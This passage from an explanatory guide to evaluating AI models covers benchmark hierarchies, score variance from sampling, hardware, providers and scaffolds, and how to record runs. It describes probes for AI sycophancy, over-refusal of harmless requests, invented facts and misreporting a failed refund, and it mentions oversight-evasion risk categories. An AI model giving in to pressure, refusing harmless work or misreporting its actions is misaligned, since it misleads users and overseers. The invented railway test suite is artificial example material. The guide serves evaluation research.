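People who quote results usually leave out the grouping and give only a model, a benchmark and a number. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fixed hierarchy so that readers can trace any number to the test behind it. Its example is the claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems.

| Level | What it is | GPT-5 example |
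|---|---|---|
| Family | Related benchmarks that measure the same thing or share an origin | MATH |
| Composite | A named collection that presents several benchmarks together | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | One evaluation with its own dataset and scoring method | MATH-500 |
| Split | A part of the benchmark | Advanced maths |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

The full path shows that "MATH" here means the advanced part of MATH-500, as published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. A benchmark that doesn't belong to a collection can skip the composite level. In the railway suite's terms, a benchmark is roughly a probe, and a split is a subset of that probe's items.

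The path matters because scores published under the same label can differ. Reuel and colleagues found that three organisations had published MATH-500 scores for GPT-5, ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%. The highest comes from Artificial Analysis but differs from the 0.994 in the example, and Reuel and colleagues don't explain why. The path identifies the test but not the settings of the run, so two results can share all five levels and still differ.

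The hierarchy also helps prevent double counting. One published record for GPT-4o contained five benchmark scores from a HELM suite plus their mean. Reuel and colleagues split the record into six results and marked the mean as a summary to keep it out of wider averages. GPT-4o's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, stayed linked to the HELM suite but could also appear beside MMLU-Pro scores from other organisations.

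Matching results in this way is difficult because organisations write the same names differently. In a hand-checked sample, Reuel and colleagues' software identified 98.3% of models correctly but only 77.4% of benchmarks. A new suite can avoid much of this trouble by giving every probe a permanent identifier from the start.

### Crossing behaviours with methods

A tester who groups probes by behaviour can still record the method each probe uses. The result is a crossed design, a grid with behaviours as rows and methods as columns. The railway company's grid might look like this, with an example item in each cell.

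| Behaviour | Direct question | Multiple choice | Conversation | Agent task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds a correct answer | The question comes with a wrong time the traveller believes | The traveller favours a wrong option | The traveller disputes the assistant's answer | A note in the booking system contradicts the official timetable |
| Doesn't invent facts | The timetable has no bicycle rules | "Not stated" is one of the options | The bicycle question follows ten ordinary ones | A search for bicycle rules finds nothing |
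| Doesn't refuse harmless requests | The traveller asks how to pack kitchen knives | The assistant chooses between helping and declining | The traveller explains an odd but innocent plan | A customer wants to cancel their own booking |
| Reports its own work truthfully | — | — | The traveller asks whether an earlier answer was wrong | A refund fails and the assistant has to report the outcome |

Comparing the probes in a row shows whether a behaviour depends on the method. GenderBench covers part of such a row with three probes. Models say whether they agree with stereotypes, judge whether men or women are more likely to say "I am emotional", and write a profile of a character with that motto. The probes all draw on the same collection of stereotypes, so differences between their results probably come more from the method than from the subject, although each format needs its own way of counting.

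Conversations can expose behaviour that a single question misses. *FIGS* (2026) criticises earlier sycophancy benchmarks for not capturing how models respond when users adapt their pressure, and tests this with 500 scenarios that each run over several turns. One language model drafted and refined the scenarios, and the creators then froze them so that every model gets the same set. Eight widely used models either gave in under sustained pressure or overcorrected when told to put accuracy first. A family that only rewards firmness would not detect the overcorrection, so a family also needs probes where the right response is to be kind or to change one's mind.

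### What an empty cell means

Two cells in the railway's grid contain a dash because the assistant has done no work that it could misreport. HELM likewise has no toxicity scores for multiple-choice tests. Any other cell without a probe is a gap, and the company should publish it as "not tested" so that nobody mistakes it for a pass. ELEPHANT's gaps are similarly visible. ELEPHANT tests for three kinds of sycophancy: validating the user's feelings, avoiding clear guidance, and accepting the user's framing of a problem. Two of its three sets of prompts cover all three kinds, but the third covers only framing, which leaves two of the nine cells empty.

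Probes can be grouped using an existing list of risks. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used the capabilities and propensities listed in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. They checked a language model's judgments against human labels, then had it sort 194,955 questions from six popular benchmarks into these categories. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions fell under the tendency to hallucinate (make up facts) and 31.2% under unreliable performance. No question covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

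The empty rows are a reason to be cautious about relying on those six benchmarks. Tests for these risks may still exist elsewhere, because Prandi and colleagues studied only collections of questions, which are unlikely to include a test of self-replication.

The full rows need checking as well. TruthfulQA is the only one of the six benchmarks that targets hallucination directly, and it supplied just 790 questions, so most of the questions in that category must come from benchmarks built for something else. A wrong answer to an anatomy question might be a hallucination or a reasoning error. The railway company should fill a cell only if someone designed the probe for that behaviour, or has at least checked that its failures reflect that behaviour.

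A grid doesn't show the rows or columns that its designers left out. HELM has no privacy column, for example, because Liang and colleagues chose metrics that they could measure without knowing how a model was made, so they published a separate list of what HELM omits. MLCommons likewise leaves bias out of AILuminate, whose single exchanges are too short for hazards that need a longer context. A reader who saw good scores in all twelve hazard categories couldn't tell from them that bias was untested.

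*The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* describes another way to find missing rows. An organisation can ask testers to attack a model freely, name the problems they find, and then sort those names into categories, rather than choosing categories first and writing prompts to fit them. A few days of unscripted conversations with the railway's assistant could reveal a problem that none of the existing families covers.

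### Overlapping probes and unequal sizes

Some probes fit two families. Suppose a traveller insists that a refund has gone through, and the assistant agrees although it saw the refund fail. It has both given in to pressure and misreported its own work. If the company counted this probe in both families, one mistake would lower two scores and look like two problems.

The simplest rule is to give each item one home family for scoring and as many tags as it needs for searching. Reuel and colleagues similarly tag each benchmark with one or more of 18 categories. The home family should depend on what the probe is meant to test. If the probe tests whether the assistant reports failed refunds, the item belongs with truthful reporting, even if the traveller is angry.

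One set of replies can support two measurements. Three GenderBench probes ask for character profiles, and Pikuliak scores the profiles for the balance of men and women and for how closely they follow stereotypes. Reusing the replies saves money, but an oddity in the prompts can distort both scores, so a reader shouldn't treat them as independent confirmation.

Families and probes also differ in size, often for reasons unrelated to importance. GenderBench's smallest probe has 149 items, while its largest, on hiring emails, has 20,000, about a third of the whole suite. Pooling all the items would let hiring emails dominate the result. In Prandi and colleagues' collection, two of the six benchmarks account for 89% of the questions.

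AILuminate avoids this problem by giving every category 1,000 prompts, but some categories cover more subjects than others. The specialised-advice category divides its prompts among elections, finance, health and law, while all 1,000 defamation prompts cover a single subject. A suite should therefore report the number of items in each family and the range of situations they cover.

### The example suite

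The railway company now has to choose between models A and B for its assistant, and tests both with a new suite of four probe families. The suite and its results are invented.

| Family | Method | Items | Model A pass rate | Model B pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding a correct answer under pressure | Conversation | 400 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Not inventing facts | Direct question | 300 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
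| Not refusing harmless requests | Direct question | 200 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Reporting its own work truthfully | Agent task | 50 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

A higher pass rate is better in every family. The pressure family has 100 scenarios, each in four wordings. In this simplified example, both models answer all 100 correctly when nobody argues, so the pass rate is also the hold rate. Model A keeps its answer in 360 of the 400 items and model B in 328. Four wordings of one dispute about a departure time provide less evidence than four different disputes would, so the family is less varied than its 400 items suggest.

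The agent family is small because each item needs a working copy of the booking system and a check of what the assistant actually did in it. It makes up about 5% of the suite's 950 items, against 42% for the pressure family. A single failure therefore moves its pass rate by two percentage points, compared with a quarter of a point in the pressure family. The agent family may still matter most to the company, because a traveller who wrongly believes a refund went through could lose money.

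The suite fills only four of the 14 workable cells in the grid, with one method for each behaviour. Model A's 0.60 in the last family could therefore mean that it tends to misreport its work, or that it does badly on agent tasks in general. The company could investigate by testing another behaviour with the same method, for instance by having both models search the booking system for bicycle rules that aren't there. If model A invented rules much more often in this test than when asked directly, the more likely problem would be agent tasks in general.

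## Why the same evaluation gives different scores

If the railway company runs its agent family on model A a second time, the model could easily pass 27 or 34 of the 50 items instead of the 30 it passed the first time, even though the items are the same. An outside consultant checking the result may find a larger difference, because they will probably use another harness and access the model through another provider. How much this should worry the company depends on what it wanted the second run to confirm.

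### Three aims of a second run

The consultant could *re-score* the first run by applying the same scoring rule to its stored transcripts. The model writes nothing new, so the result should again be exactly 0.60. Any difference must come from the scoring, for instance from a judge that changes its verdict.

Or the consultant could *re-run* the setup, sending the same 50 items to the same model with the same settings. The score can now also change because the model's replies may differ.

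To *replicate* the finding, the consultant would write new items, perhaps about seat reservations instead of refunds, and check whether model B still reports its work more truthfully than model A. This result would be the most useful to the company, because its customers will never send exactly those 50 requests. It would also be the hardest to interpret if it differed from the original, since the new items may test something slightly different.

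| Aim | What stays the same | What can change the score |
|---|---|---|
| Re-score stored outputs | Replies and scoring rule | Answer extraction, bugs in the scoring code, the judge |
| Re-run the same setup | Items, model name and settings | All of the above, plus random sampling, server load, the provider, computing resources and silent updates |
| Replicate with new items | The claim | All of the above, plus the choice of items, prompt wording and the agent's software |

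Prompt wording and agent software should also stay the same in a re-run, but published results often leave them out, so whoever repeats the run has to guess what they were.

### Random sampling

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a score for every possible next token. The serving software turns these scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. The *temperature* setting controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. The model then continues from the drawn token, so one unusual draw near the start can lead to a very different reply.

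Randomness affects agents' scores especially strongly because agents act on the results of their own earlier steps. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this effect on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 tasks that involve fixing reported faults in real software. They tested three models in two *scaffolds* (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it in a loop) and at two temperatures, with ten runs of each setup. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the setup. A reported gain of two or three points based on single runs may therefore be due to chance.

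One of the models, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of the tasks in an average run. With five attempts per task, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time. Model A's score of 0.60 in the railway's evaluation could also include items that it passes only some of the time. If model A always passes the same 30 items, a re-run will give 0.60 again. If it passes each item about 60% of the time, a re-run could easily differ by three or four items. With only one trial per item, the company can't tell which is true.

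### Why temperature zero doesn't fix it

The same prompt often gives different replies even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the highest-scoring token. When Bjarnason and colleagues lowered the temperature of Qwen3-32B from 0.6 to zero in one scaffold, the standard deviation between runs rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains how this happens:

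1. Computers round numbers. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 is still 1000.
2. Rounding makes the order of a sum matter. Adding 4 to 1000 twice gives 1000, but adding the two fours first gives 1000 + 8, which rounds to 1010.
3. A server processes many users' requests together in a *batch*. The fastest way to split up a long sum depends on the size of the batch, so the order of the additions does too.
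4. The size of the batch depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different token scores at different times.
5. This rarely matters when one token is far ahead. If the top two are almost tied, a tiny difference can swap them, and the reply continues from a different word.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead attributes the changing order to the timing of parallel operations on the graphics chip. Thinking Machines Lab disagrees, because a language model normally produces text without any operation whose result depends on which processor core finishes first. In its test, a chip repeated the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times and gave identical results every time. If timing were the cause, even a company with its own server and a fixed batch couldn't count on identical replies.

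A second experiment supports the batch explanation. Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of the sums, all 1,000 replies were the same.

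Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, tested the claim about near-ties on a small model. Moving from a batch of 1 to a batch of 32 changed the top token in 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%), all of them among the 4.3% of steps where the top two scores were closest. If every step carried that 0.19% risk independently, a 300-token reply would have about a 43% chance of containing at least one change.

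They also found that the effect of batch size can depend on text length. With texts of 512 tokens, one model's scores didn't depend on batch size. With 384 tokens, they were unaffected at a batch size of 32 but changed at 8 and 16. Someone who tested only 512 tokens would wrongly conclude that the server always gives the same score for the same text.

A model's score can vary with the hardware and batch size, even at temperature zero. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at that temperature on twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy on AIME'24, a maths competition, had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the twelve setups. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each answer is worth more than three points. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point.

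A random seed controls only the random draws, so fixing it won't remove the numerical differences. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that these need a fix in the serving software. Thinking Machines Lab's fix increased the time for one job from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown of about 34% for the serving program SGLang. Calculating with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones also works well. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty saw no changed tokens at that precision, but it required roughly twice the memory and computation.

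Whoever runs the server can apply these fixes. A railway that rents a hosted model usually can't choose how the provider's server adds numbers, so it has to run each item several times and report the spread of results.

### Providers and interfaces

Several companies often host the same open model, and they don't all serve it equally well. In a newsletter post on why benchmarking is hard, Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmarks, describes a test of several open models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, in which only the provider changed. Every model's score varied between providers. Some providers returned empty or cut-off replies. Others rejected requests because of rate limits, or allowed shorter replies than they advertised. Requests for gpt-oss that went through the marketplace OpenRouter reached Amazon Bedrock without the right setting for reasoning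 effort, so the model did equally well at "low", "medium" and "high". These faults affected newer models more than established ones.

Epoch AI counted a request that still failed after several retries as a wrong answer, so an unreliable provider could make a model look worse than it was. It doesn't normally do this in its published results. The railway could do the same by accident. If three of model A's 30 successful items had timed out, its pass rate would have been 0.54, and nobody could have told from the score that the network was at fault.

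The interface can change the score even with a single provider. MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on tau-bench, which tests customer-service agents, between its own interface and the OpenAI-style one that most tools use. This difference is larger than the gap between models A and B in the agent family.

### Prompt wording and format

In late 2024 the AI safety institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested one model, Llama-3.1 405B, on the same benchmarks. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports that on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Singapore first got 89.9%, against 94.8% for the UK and 96.4% for the US. The teams shared their code, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to how their software extracted the final answer and to limits on reply length. Singapore's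 corrected score was 96.2%.

The gap on SQuAD2.0 was deliberate. Like the railway's bicycle probe, this benchmark includes some questions that the supplied passage doesn't answer. The UK gave basic instructions and scored 73.3. Singapore added four worked examples and scored 77.5. The US team told the model to reason step by step, spent extra time refining detailed instructions, and scored 82.7. All three tested the same model, but a reader who saw only the UK and US scores might have thought they came from two generations of it. Because the prompts differed in several ways at once, we can't tell from the exercise which change helped most.

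Smaller changes may matter less. Epoch AI compared four public implementations of GPQA-Diamond and found four different prompts, with default temperatures from 0 to 1. When it tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Repeated runs of a single setup varied about as much, so the wording may have had no effect. The railway shouldn't assume the same of its propensity probes, because new wording can change the behaviour being measured.

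### Agent scaffolds

An agent's score depends on its tools, on how much of the conversation its scaffold keeps, and on whether it gets a chance to check its work. According to Epoch AI, switching the scaffold changed SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

In the largest comparison of models and scaffolds (which the paper calls "harnesses"), *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks. They ran each model both in its developer's own scaffold, such as Claude Code or Codex, and in a common one called Terminus-2, with three trials per task. After adjusting for the difficulty of each benchmark, the best and worst models were 0.451 apart on a scale from 0 to 1 and the best and worst scaffolds were 0.087 apart, so the choice of model made 5.2 times as much difference as the choice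 of scaffold.

That ratio depends on which models took part. The eight ranged from GPT-5-nano, a small and cheap model, to some of the strongest available in early 2026, so the gap between best and worst was bound to be wide. A company usually chooses between models of similar strength, and a scaffold effect of almost nine points could then determine which one it picks. According to Shi and colleagues, scaffolds differ because Claude Code and Codex let a model go back and correct itself, whereas Terminus-2 makes it plan, execute and finish, with no built-in step for checking.

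### Computing resources

Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work through a command line, didn't match the official leaderboard. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* traces the mismatch to memory limits. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system shut down a task as soon as it exceeded the recommended amount, while the leaderboard's system tolerated short spikes.

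The engineers then ran the same model and tasks under six settings, from a strict limit to no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the strictest one. Infrastructure errors, as opposed to mistakes by the model, fell from 5.8% of tasks to 0.5%.

Tripling the memory allowance removed most of the infrastructure errors but barely changed the success rate, because most of the interrupted attempts were failing anyway. Increases beyond that point did help agents succeed. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large set of data-science tools, which crashes unless memory is plentiful. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need much less. Raising the limit therefore shifts the advantage from agents that use little memory to agents that make good use of heavy tools.

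The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to distrust leads of less than 3 points on agent benchmarks unless the setups are known to match. It also recommends two limits for each task, a guaranteed amount and a higher cut-off, chosen so that scores at the two limits differ by no more than noise. If the railway's test copy of the booking system runs out of memory halfway through a refund, the assistant may fail the item without having misreported anything.

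### Silent updates to hosted models

Even an exact copy of the setup fails to reproduce the original evaluation if the provider has since changed the model. Providers adjust models to block new attacks or save money, and they replace the software and chips that run them. A dated model name is only a partial safeguard, because an endpoint can keep a label such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06 while its configuration changes. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) is about this kind of drift.

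Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints (the addresses through which customers reach hosted models) from 10 providers for such changes. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it reported for the first token of the reply. Because these probabilities always fluctuate a little, the researchers looked for lasting shifts in their averages, and found 37 suspected changes. At GPT-4.1's prices, the method would cost about 14 cents per endpoint per year.

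Some of the 37 cases may not invalidate an evaluation. In laboratory tests the method could detect a single step of extra training, which might not affect any probe, and it can't distinguish a new model from new chips. It also requires the provider to report probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints on OpenRouter did. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) avoids this requirement by using the near-ties that make a model's output hard to reproduce. Its method finds prompts for which the leading first tokens are almost equally likely, so that a change to the model is easy to detect from a shift in the mix of replies.

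A company can use either method to decide when to re-run its suite. If the probabilities have shifted since model A scored 0.60, that score may be for a version of the model that has since been replaced.

### When the harness causes the difference

LLaMA 65B has published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The whole gap came from using different harnesses, and Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) use this case in *Every Eval Ever* to argue for a common record format. Their collection of results for more than 22,000 models contains other score differences caused by the software.

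One concerns perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts a text, where lower is better. Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 on the WikiText dataset according to one script and 8.79 according to the LM Evaluation Harness. Both start from the same total loss, which is the sum of the model's prediction errors, and both apply the same formula:

perplexity = e^(total loss ÷ number of units)

The script averages the loss over tokens, while the harness averages it over words. Since Llama-2 splits this text into about 1.28 tokens per word, dividing by words gives a larger average loss and a higher perplexity. Both figures are valid, but they shouldn't be compared with each other. Another model, OPT-6.7B, scores 10.86 by tokens and 12.29 by words. Comparing Llama-2's word figure with OPT's token figure would make the two models look much closer than they are by either measure.

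Batzner and colleagues also tried to reproduce official HELM results for three models on fourteen benchmarks, comparing the scores item by item. They couldn't compare any items on the Entity-Matching benchmark. Both runs had followed the same HELM recipe, but a change in the data-processing software had altered the order of the rows, so the recipe selected different items.

The fault was different on a synthetic reasoning benchmark. The official replies from Pythia, an open model, were empty and scored zero, while a local copy wrote real answers and scored low but above zero. Re-scoring the official outputs would have reproduced the zero exactly, so agreement in re-scoring is no evidence that the first run worked. On WikiFact, which tests factual knowledge, about 92% of the item scores agreed, and random sampling could explain the rest. Some smaller disagreements on other benchmarks remain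 unexplained, partly because the records lack details of how the models were served.

Such faults are common enough to study in large numbers. Zhao and colleagues collected 19,638 issues (bug reports, feature requests and questions) from the public trackers of the 57 harnesses they studied, and kept the 16,560 that affected evaluation runs. Two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, and a language model classified the rest by stage and cause.

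The specification stage, where users connect models, datasets and judges, produced 41.4% of the issues. The most common causes overall were missing features (24.3%), poor documentation (20.3%) and missing checks on inputs or outputs (17.2%). Broken outside software and incompatible environments caused 36.2% of installation issues. In the assessment stage, errors in scoring code caused 25.9% of issues and missing checks caused 22.5%.

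Scoring errors make up only 8.3% of all issues, but they are the most dangerous for reproducibility because the harness usually shows no error message. For example, a widely used function for scoring image analysis ignored areas that a model had marked wrongly instead of penalising them. The scores looked plausible, so nobody noticed the error until a user compared the function with another implementation. In another case, Llama-2-7B scored 0.615 or 0.070 on the same trivia questions, depending on which of two programs ran the model.

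The 8.3% probably understates the problem, because people can't report silent errors they haven't noticed. Zhao and colleagues also ranked issues by how often they were reported, without weighing severity, so a missing dashboard counts as much as a wrong score. It is therefore worth checking scoring code the same way as a judge, on a few labelled replies before each run.

### The same settings for every model, or the best for each?

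If prompts, scaffolds and memory limits all affect scores, an evaluator comparing two models has to decide whether to give both the same settings or give each the settings that suit it.

Epoch AI recommends comparing models on a standard scaffold. If testers adapt the scaffold to each model, they will be tempted to keep adjusting it until the score goes up, and nobody can then tell how much of the result is due to the model. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, gives an example of scores published without a common standard. In early September 2026, four developers published scores on the coding benchmark DeepSWE, ranging from 67.4% for Fable 5.1 to 75.4% for Muse Spark 1.3. The scores came from different and only partly disclosed setups, so they don't reliably rank the models.

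Scores for older models also varied. Anthropic and Google both listed Claude Opus 5 at 75.4% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, while Meta listed it at 68.3%. Google had copied its figure from Anthropic, so the two matching scores come from one measurement. On AutomationBench, Anthropic reported 26.9% for Opus 5 and Meta reported 50.3%. Marie doesn't object to reusing a published score if the setup is the same, but he complains that a new model may get a fresh run with the latest scaffold and the highest reasoning setting, while its rivals appear with older or less favourable results.

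Giving every model the same settings can also be unfair, even if the aim is repeatable results. When Bjarnason and colleagues set the temperature to zero, DeepSWE-preview's score fell from 31.4% to 20.4% in one scaffold, while Devstral-2's stayed at about 64%. Scaffolds can favour one model in the same way. In Batzner and colleagues' collection, switching from the CORE-Agent scaffold to Claude Code substantially raised the accuracy of one version of Claude Opus on a research benchmark and lowered that of another.

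There is a strong case for tuning capability probes, because a poor prompt makes a model look less capable than it is. If the capability is dangerous, underestimating it is worse than an untidy comparison. Most objections to tuning are about unequal tuning. Evaluators can meet them by spending the same effort on tuning each model and publishing the results under standard settings alongside the tuned ones. Equal effort won't guarantee equal benefit, especially if the testers know one model better. But if the models rank in the same order under both settings, the choice between them matters much less.

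The railway company has an easier decision because it is testing a product. It should give both models the assistant's real instructions and booking tools, and use the temperature and interface that each model's developer recommends. If the company is willing to rewrite the instructions for whichever model it buys, it can do so for both before the final run. Any wording that makes model A report failed refunds more truthfully must also go into the product, or the score will not apply to the assistant that travellers use.

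## What a run must record

Suppose the railway company chooses model A, runs the suite again six months later, and finds that the agent family's pass rate has risen from 0.60 to 0.74. The model may have improved, the provider may have replaced it, or a colleague may have corrected the scoring script. The company can find out which only if it kept a good enough record of the first run.

### The record, layer by layer

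| Layer | What to store | Question nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and access route | Exact model name, provider, interface, whether safeguards were on | Did both runs test the same model? |
| Probe, dataset and scorer | A version number and a fingerprint of each file | Did both runs use the same items and the same scoring rule? |
| Prompts as sent | The full text that reached the model | What did the tester really ask? |
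| Generation settings | Temperature, reply limit, reasoning effort, trials per item | Did one run cut replies short or allow less reasoning? |
| Harness and environment | Code version, software packages, memory limits | Did the software cause the difference? |
| Trial outputs | Every reply, tool call, tool result and score | Which items went from fail to pass? |
| Judge log | The judge's input, rubric and verdict | Did the assistant do better, or did the judge become more lenient? |
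| Errors, retries, exclusions | Every failed attempt and every dropped item, with the reason | How many failures were technical faults? |
| Purpose of the run | Debugging, tuning or final | Is this the only final run or the best of several? |

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends keeping most of this, with separate logs for the tested model and the judge.

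A run should record the prompt as sent in its own layer because it can differ from the template on file. The harness fills in the slots, adds the assistant's instructions and tool descriptions, and may drop old messages when a conversation gets too long. If it dropped the timetable, a model that answered that it couldn't find the last train would fail the item even though the prompt no longer contained the answer. The template would look fine, so the cause would be visible only in the full prompt.

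The judge's input can go wrong in the same way, for instance if the harness cuts off a long reply before passing it to the judge. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) therefore recommends logging the judge's input, rubric and decision next to the answer it graded.

The record of a run should include retries, which are easy to overlook. Suppose the test copy of the booking system crashes in 4 of the 50 agent trials and the harness restarts them without logging it. This is harmless if the crashes are random, but if the system crashes because the assistant sends the same refund request dozens of times, the retry erases a real failure. Dropping the four trials instead of retrying them also changes the score. If model A failed all four, its 30 passes are now out of 46 rather than 50, raising its score from 0.60 to 0.65.

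A run's purpose is the easiest thing to record. A tester who runs the suite seven times while fixing bugs, then reports the seventh run, has done nothing wrong. But a reader who sees only that log can't tell this apart from running the suite seven times and choosing the best score. The Network advises tagging every log with its purpose and its relation to other runs, and keeping a list of the settings the evaluator tried and discarded.

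A sensible rule for an evaluator with little money is to record first whatever nobody can reconstruct later. Transcripts therefore come before pass rates, because the evaluator can always recalculate a pass rate from the transcripts.

### A manifest for the railway suite

A *manifest* is a machine-readable file that lists the exact versions and settings of everything used in a run. It identifies each file by its *content hash*, a short string computed from the file's contents. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash.

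It also uses *semantic versions*, which consist of three numbers, such as 1.2.0. Under the Network's scheme, the first number goes up when the design changes significantly, the second for additions or adjustments, and the third for bug fixes.

Here is a shortened manifest for the run on model A. Like the suite, its contents are invented.

```yaml
run_id: 7c1e4b52-3f0a-4d7e-9a61-0b8f2c5d6e13
purpose: final              # or: debug, tuning
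date: 2026-11-16
suite: railway-assistant 1.0.0
model:
  name: model-a-2026-09-30
  provider: ExampleCloud
  interface: chat-v2
  safeguards: on
settings:
  temperature: 0.7
  max_tokens: 2000
  trials_per_item: 1
harness:
  name: inspect
  code_commit: 4e1d09a
  container: sha256:b7702f...
families:
  - id: holds-correct-answer
    version: 1.0.0
    items: 400
    data: sha256:1fa94c...
    scorer: exact-match 1.0.2
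  - id: no-invented-facts
    version: 1.2.0
    items: 300
    data: sha256:c03e71...
    scorer: judge-rubric 2.0.0
    judge_model: judge-x-2026-08-01
  # the other two families follow in the same form
errors: {timeouts: 4, retried: 4, excluded: 0}
files:
  prompts_and_transcripts: sha256:5d18aa...
  judge_log: sha256:e94b06...
```

The version number shows how large the author thought a change was. The hash changes with any edit, even if nobody updated the version. The code commit likewise identifies the exact state of the evaluation code.

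A hash identifies a file without preserving it, so the company has to keep the files as well. The company also can't hash a model it rents, so the manifest won't show an unannounced update by the provider. The harness should write the manifest automatically, because people who fill it in by hand tend to copy the last one and forget a line.

### Every Eval Ever

If every evaluator invents a different manifest, nobody can search or compare them. Batzner and colleagues designed Every Eval Ever as a common format, with a public collection that held more than 200,000 results in May 2026. About 40 researchers gave structured feedback on the design. A record covers one run and has five blocks:

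- **Source:** who ran the evaluation, whether they also developed the model, and whether the score comes from an actual run or from a paper or leaderboard.
- **Model:** its name, and the hosted service or local software that ran it.
- **Generation settings:** temperature, number of samples and so on. An unknown setting stays marked as missing, so no default value can pass for a recorded one.
- **Results:** one entry per metric, with its range and whether higher is better.
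- **Item-level data:** prompts, replies and scores for each item. For agents, this includes tool calls and their results.

The format accepts partial records. A stricter one would have excluded most published results, but under this one a valid record can be almost empty. The project's automatic validator checks that the required fields exist and have the right type, so a record that passes may still lack what someone needs to repeat the run.

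Batzner and colleagues also give each run a random unique ID. An ID calculated from the model, benchmark and settings would make two separate runs with the same settings look like one, even though their scores can differ. The drawback of random IDs is that a run uploaded twice can appear as two, so analysts must find the duplicates.

The fifth block is optional and sits in a separate, linked file. This keeps the main record small enough to search and still lets readers reanalyse the replies. Accepted records never change. Contributors publish corrections and retractions beside them, so a reader can still see which figure an older analysis used.

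The standard includes only fields that at least one existing framework or publication already reported. This keeps the format practical but also makes it depend on current reporting habits. For example, it still only partially supports evaluations with several agents.

### Inspect's logs and the NIST draft

An Inspect log comes straight from the harness and contains far more detail about a single run. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends frameworks like Inspect because their logs are already organised for searching. The UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), METR and others produced the paper jointly. The railway can keep the full logs and publish a converted record, because Every Eval Ever has a converter for Inspect logs, as well as for HELM and the LM Evaluation Harness.

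NIST AI 800-2 gives evaluators voluntary guidance but no file format. CAISI, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), released it as an initial public draft on January 30, 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft's three parts cover defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results.

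The comment period ended on March 31, but the document still appears to be a draft. In early December, NIST's list of announcements included newer drafts on other subjects but no final version of AI 800-2. The Network's guidance of July 2026 builds on the January draft and refers readers to it for details on versioning and settings. An evaluation report that cites AI 800-2 should therefore give the draft's date.

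### How much evaluators publish

Reuel and colleagues checked 50,461 published results, each a combination of one model, one benchmark and one metric. They looked for only a few fields: temperature and maximum reply length, plus, for agents, the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. Of the results, 96.5% lacked at least one field, 95.6% lacked the maximum reply length and 93.9% lacked the temperature. No agent result included an evaluation plan or run limits.

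Reuel and colleagues compared developers' results with independent evaluators' results for the same 180 model-benchmark pairs. The developers' results contained none of the basic fields, while the independent results contained 16.6% of them on average.

These figures cover what evaluators publish. A developer may have complete logs in-house, but those don't help an outsider who wants to repeat the run. The remaining 3.5% aren't necessarily repeatable either, because the minimal set leaves out random seeds and hardware.

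Reuel and colleagues also measured how well 635 benchmarks were documented, using 28 fields that include the benchmark's goals, intended uses and known limitations. The median benchmark had 10.7% of these fields filled in, or about three. This figure is harder to interpret because much of the information came from automatically generated benchmark cards, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. A benchmark with a thorough paper but no card could therefore get a low score, so the median partly reflects how many benchmarks the software covered.

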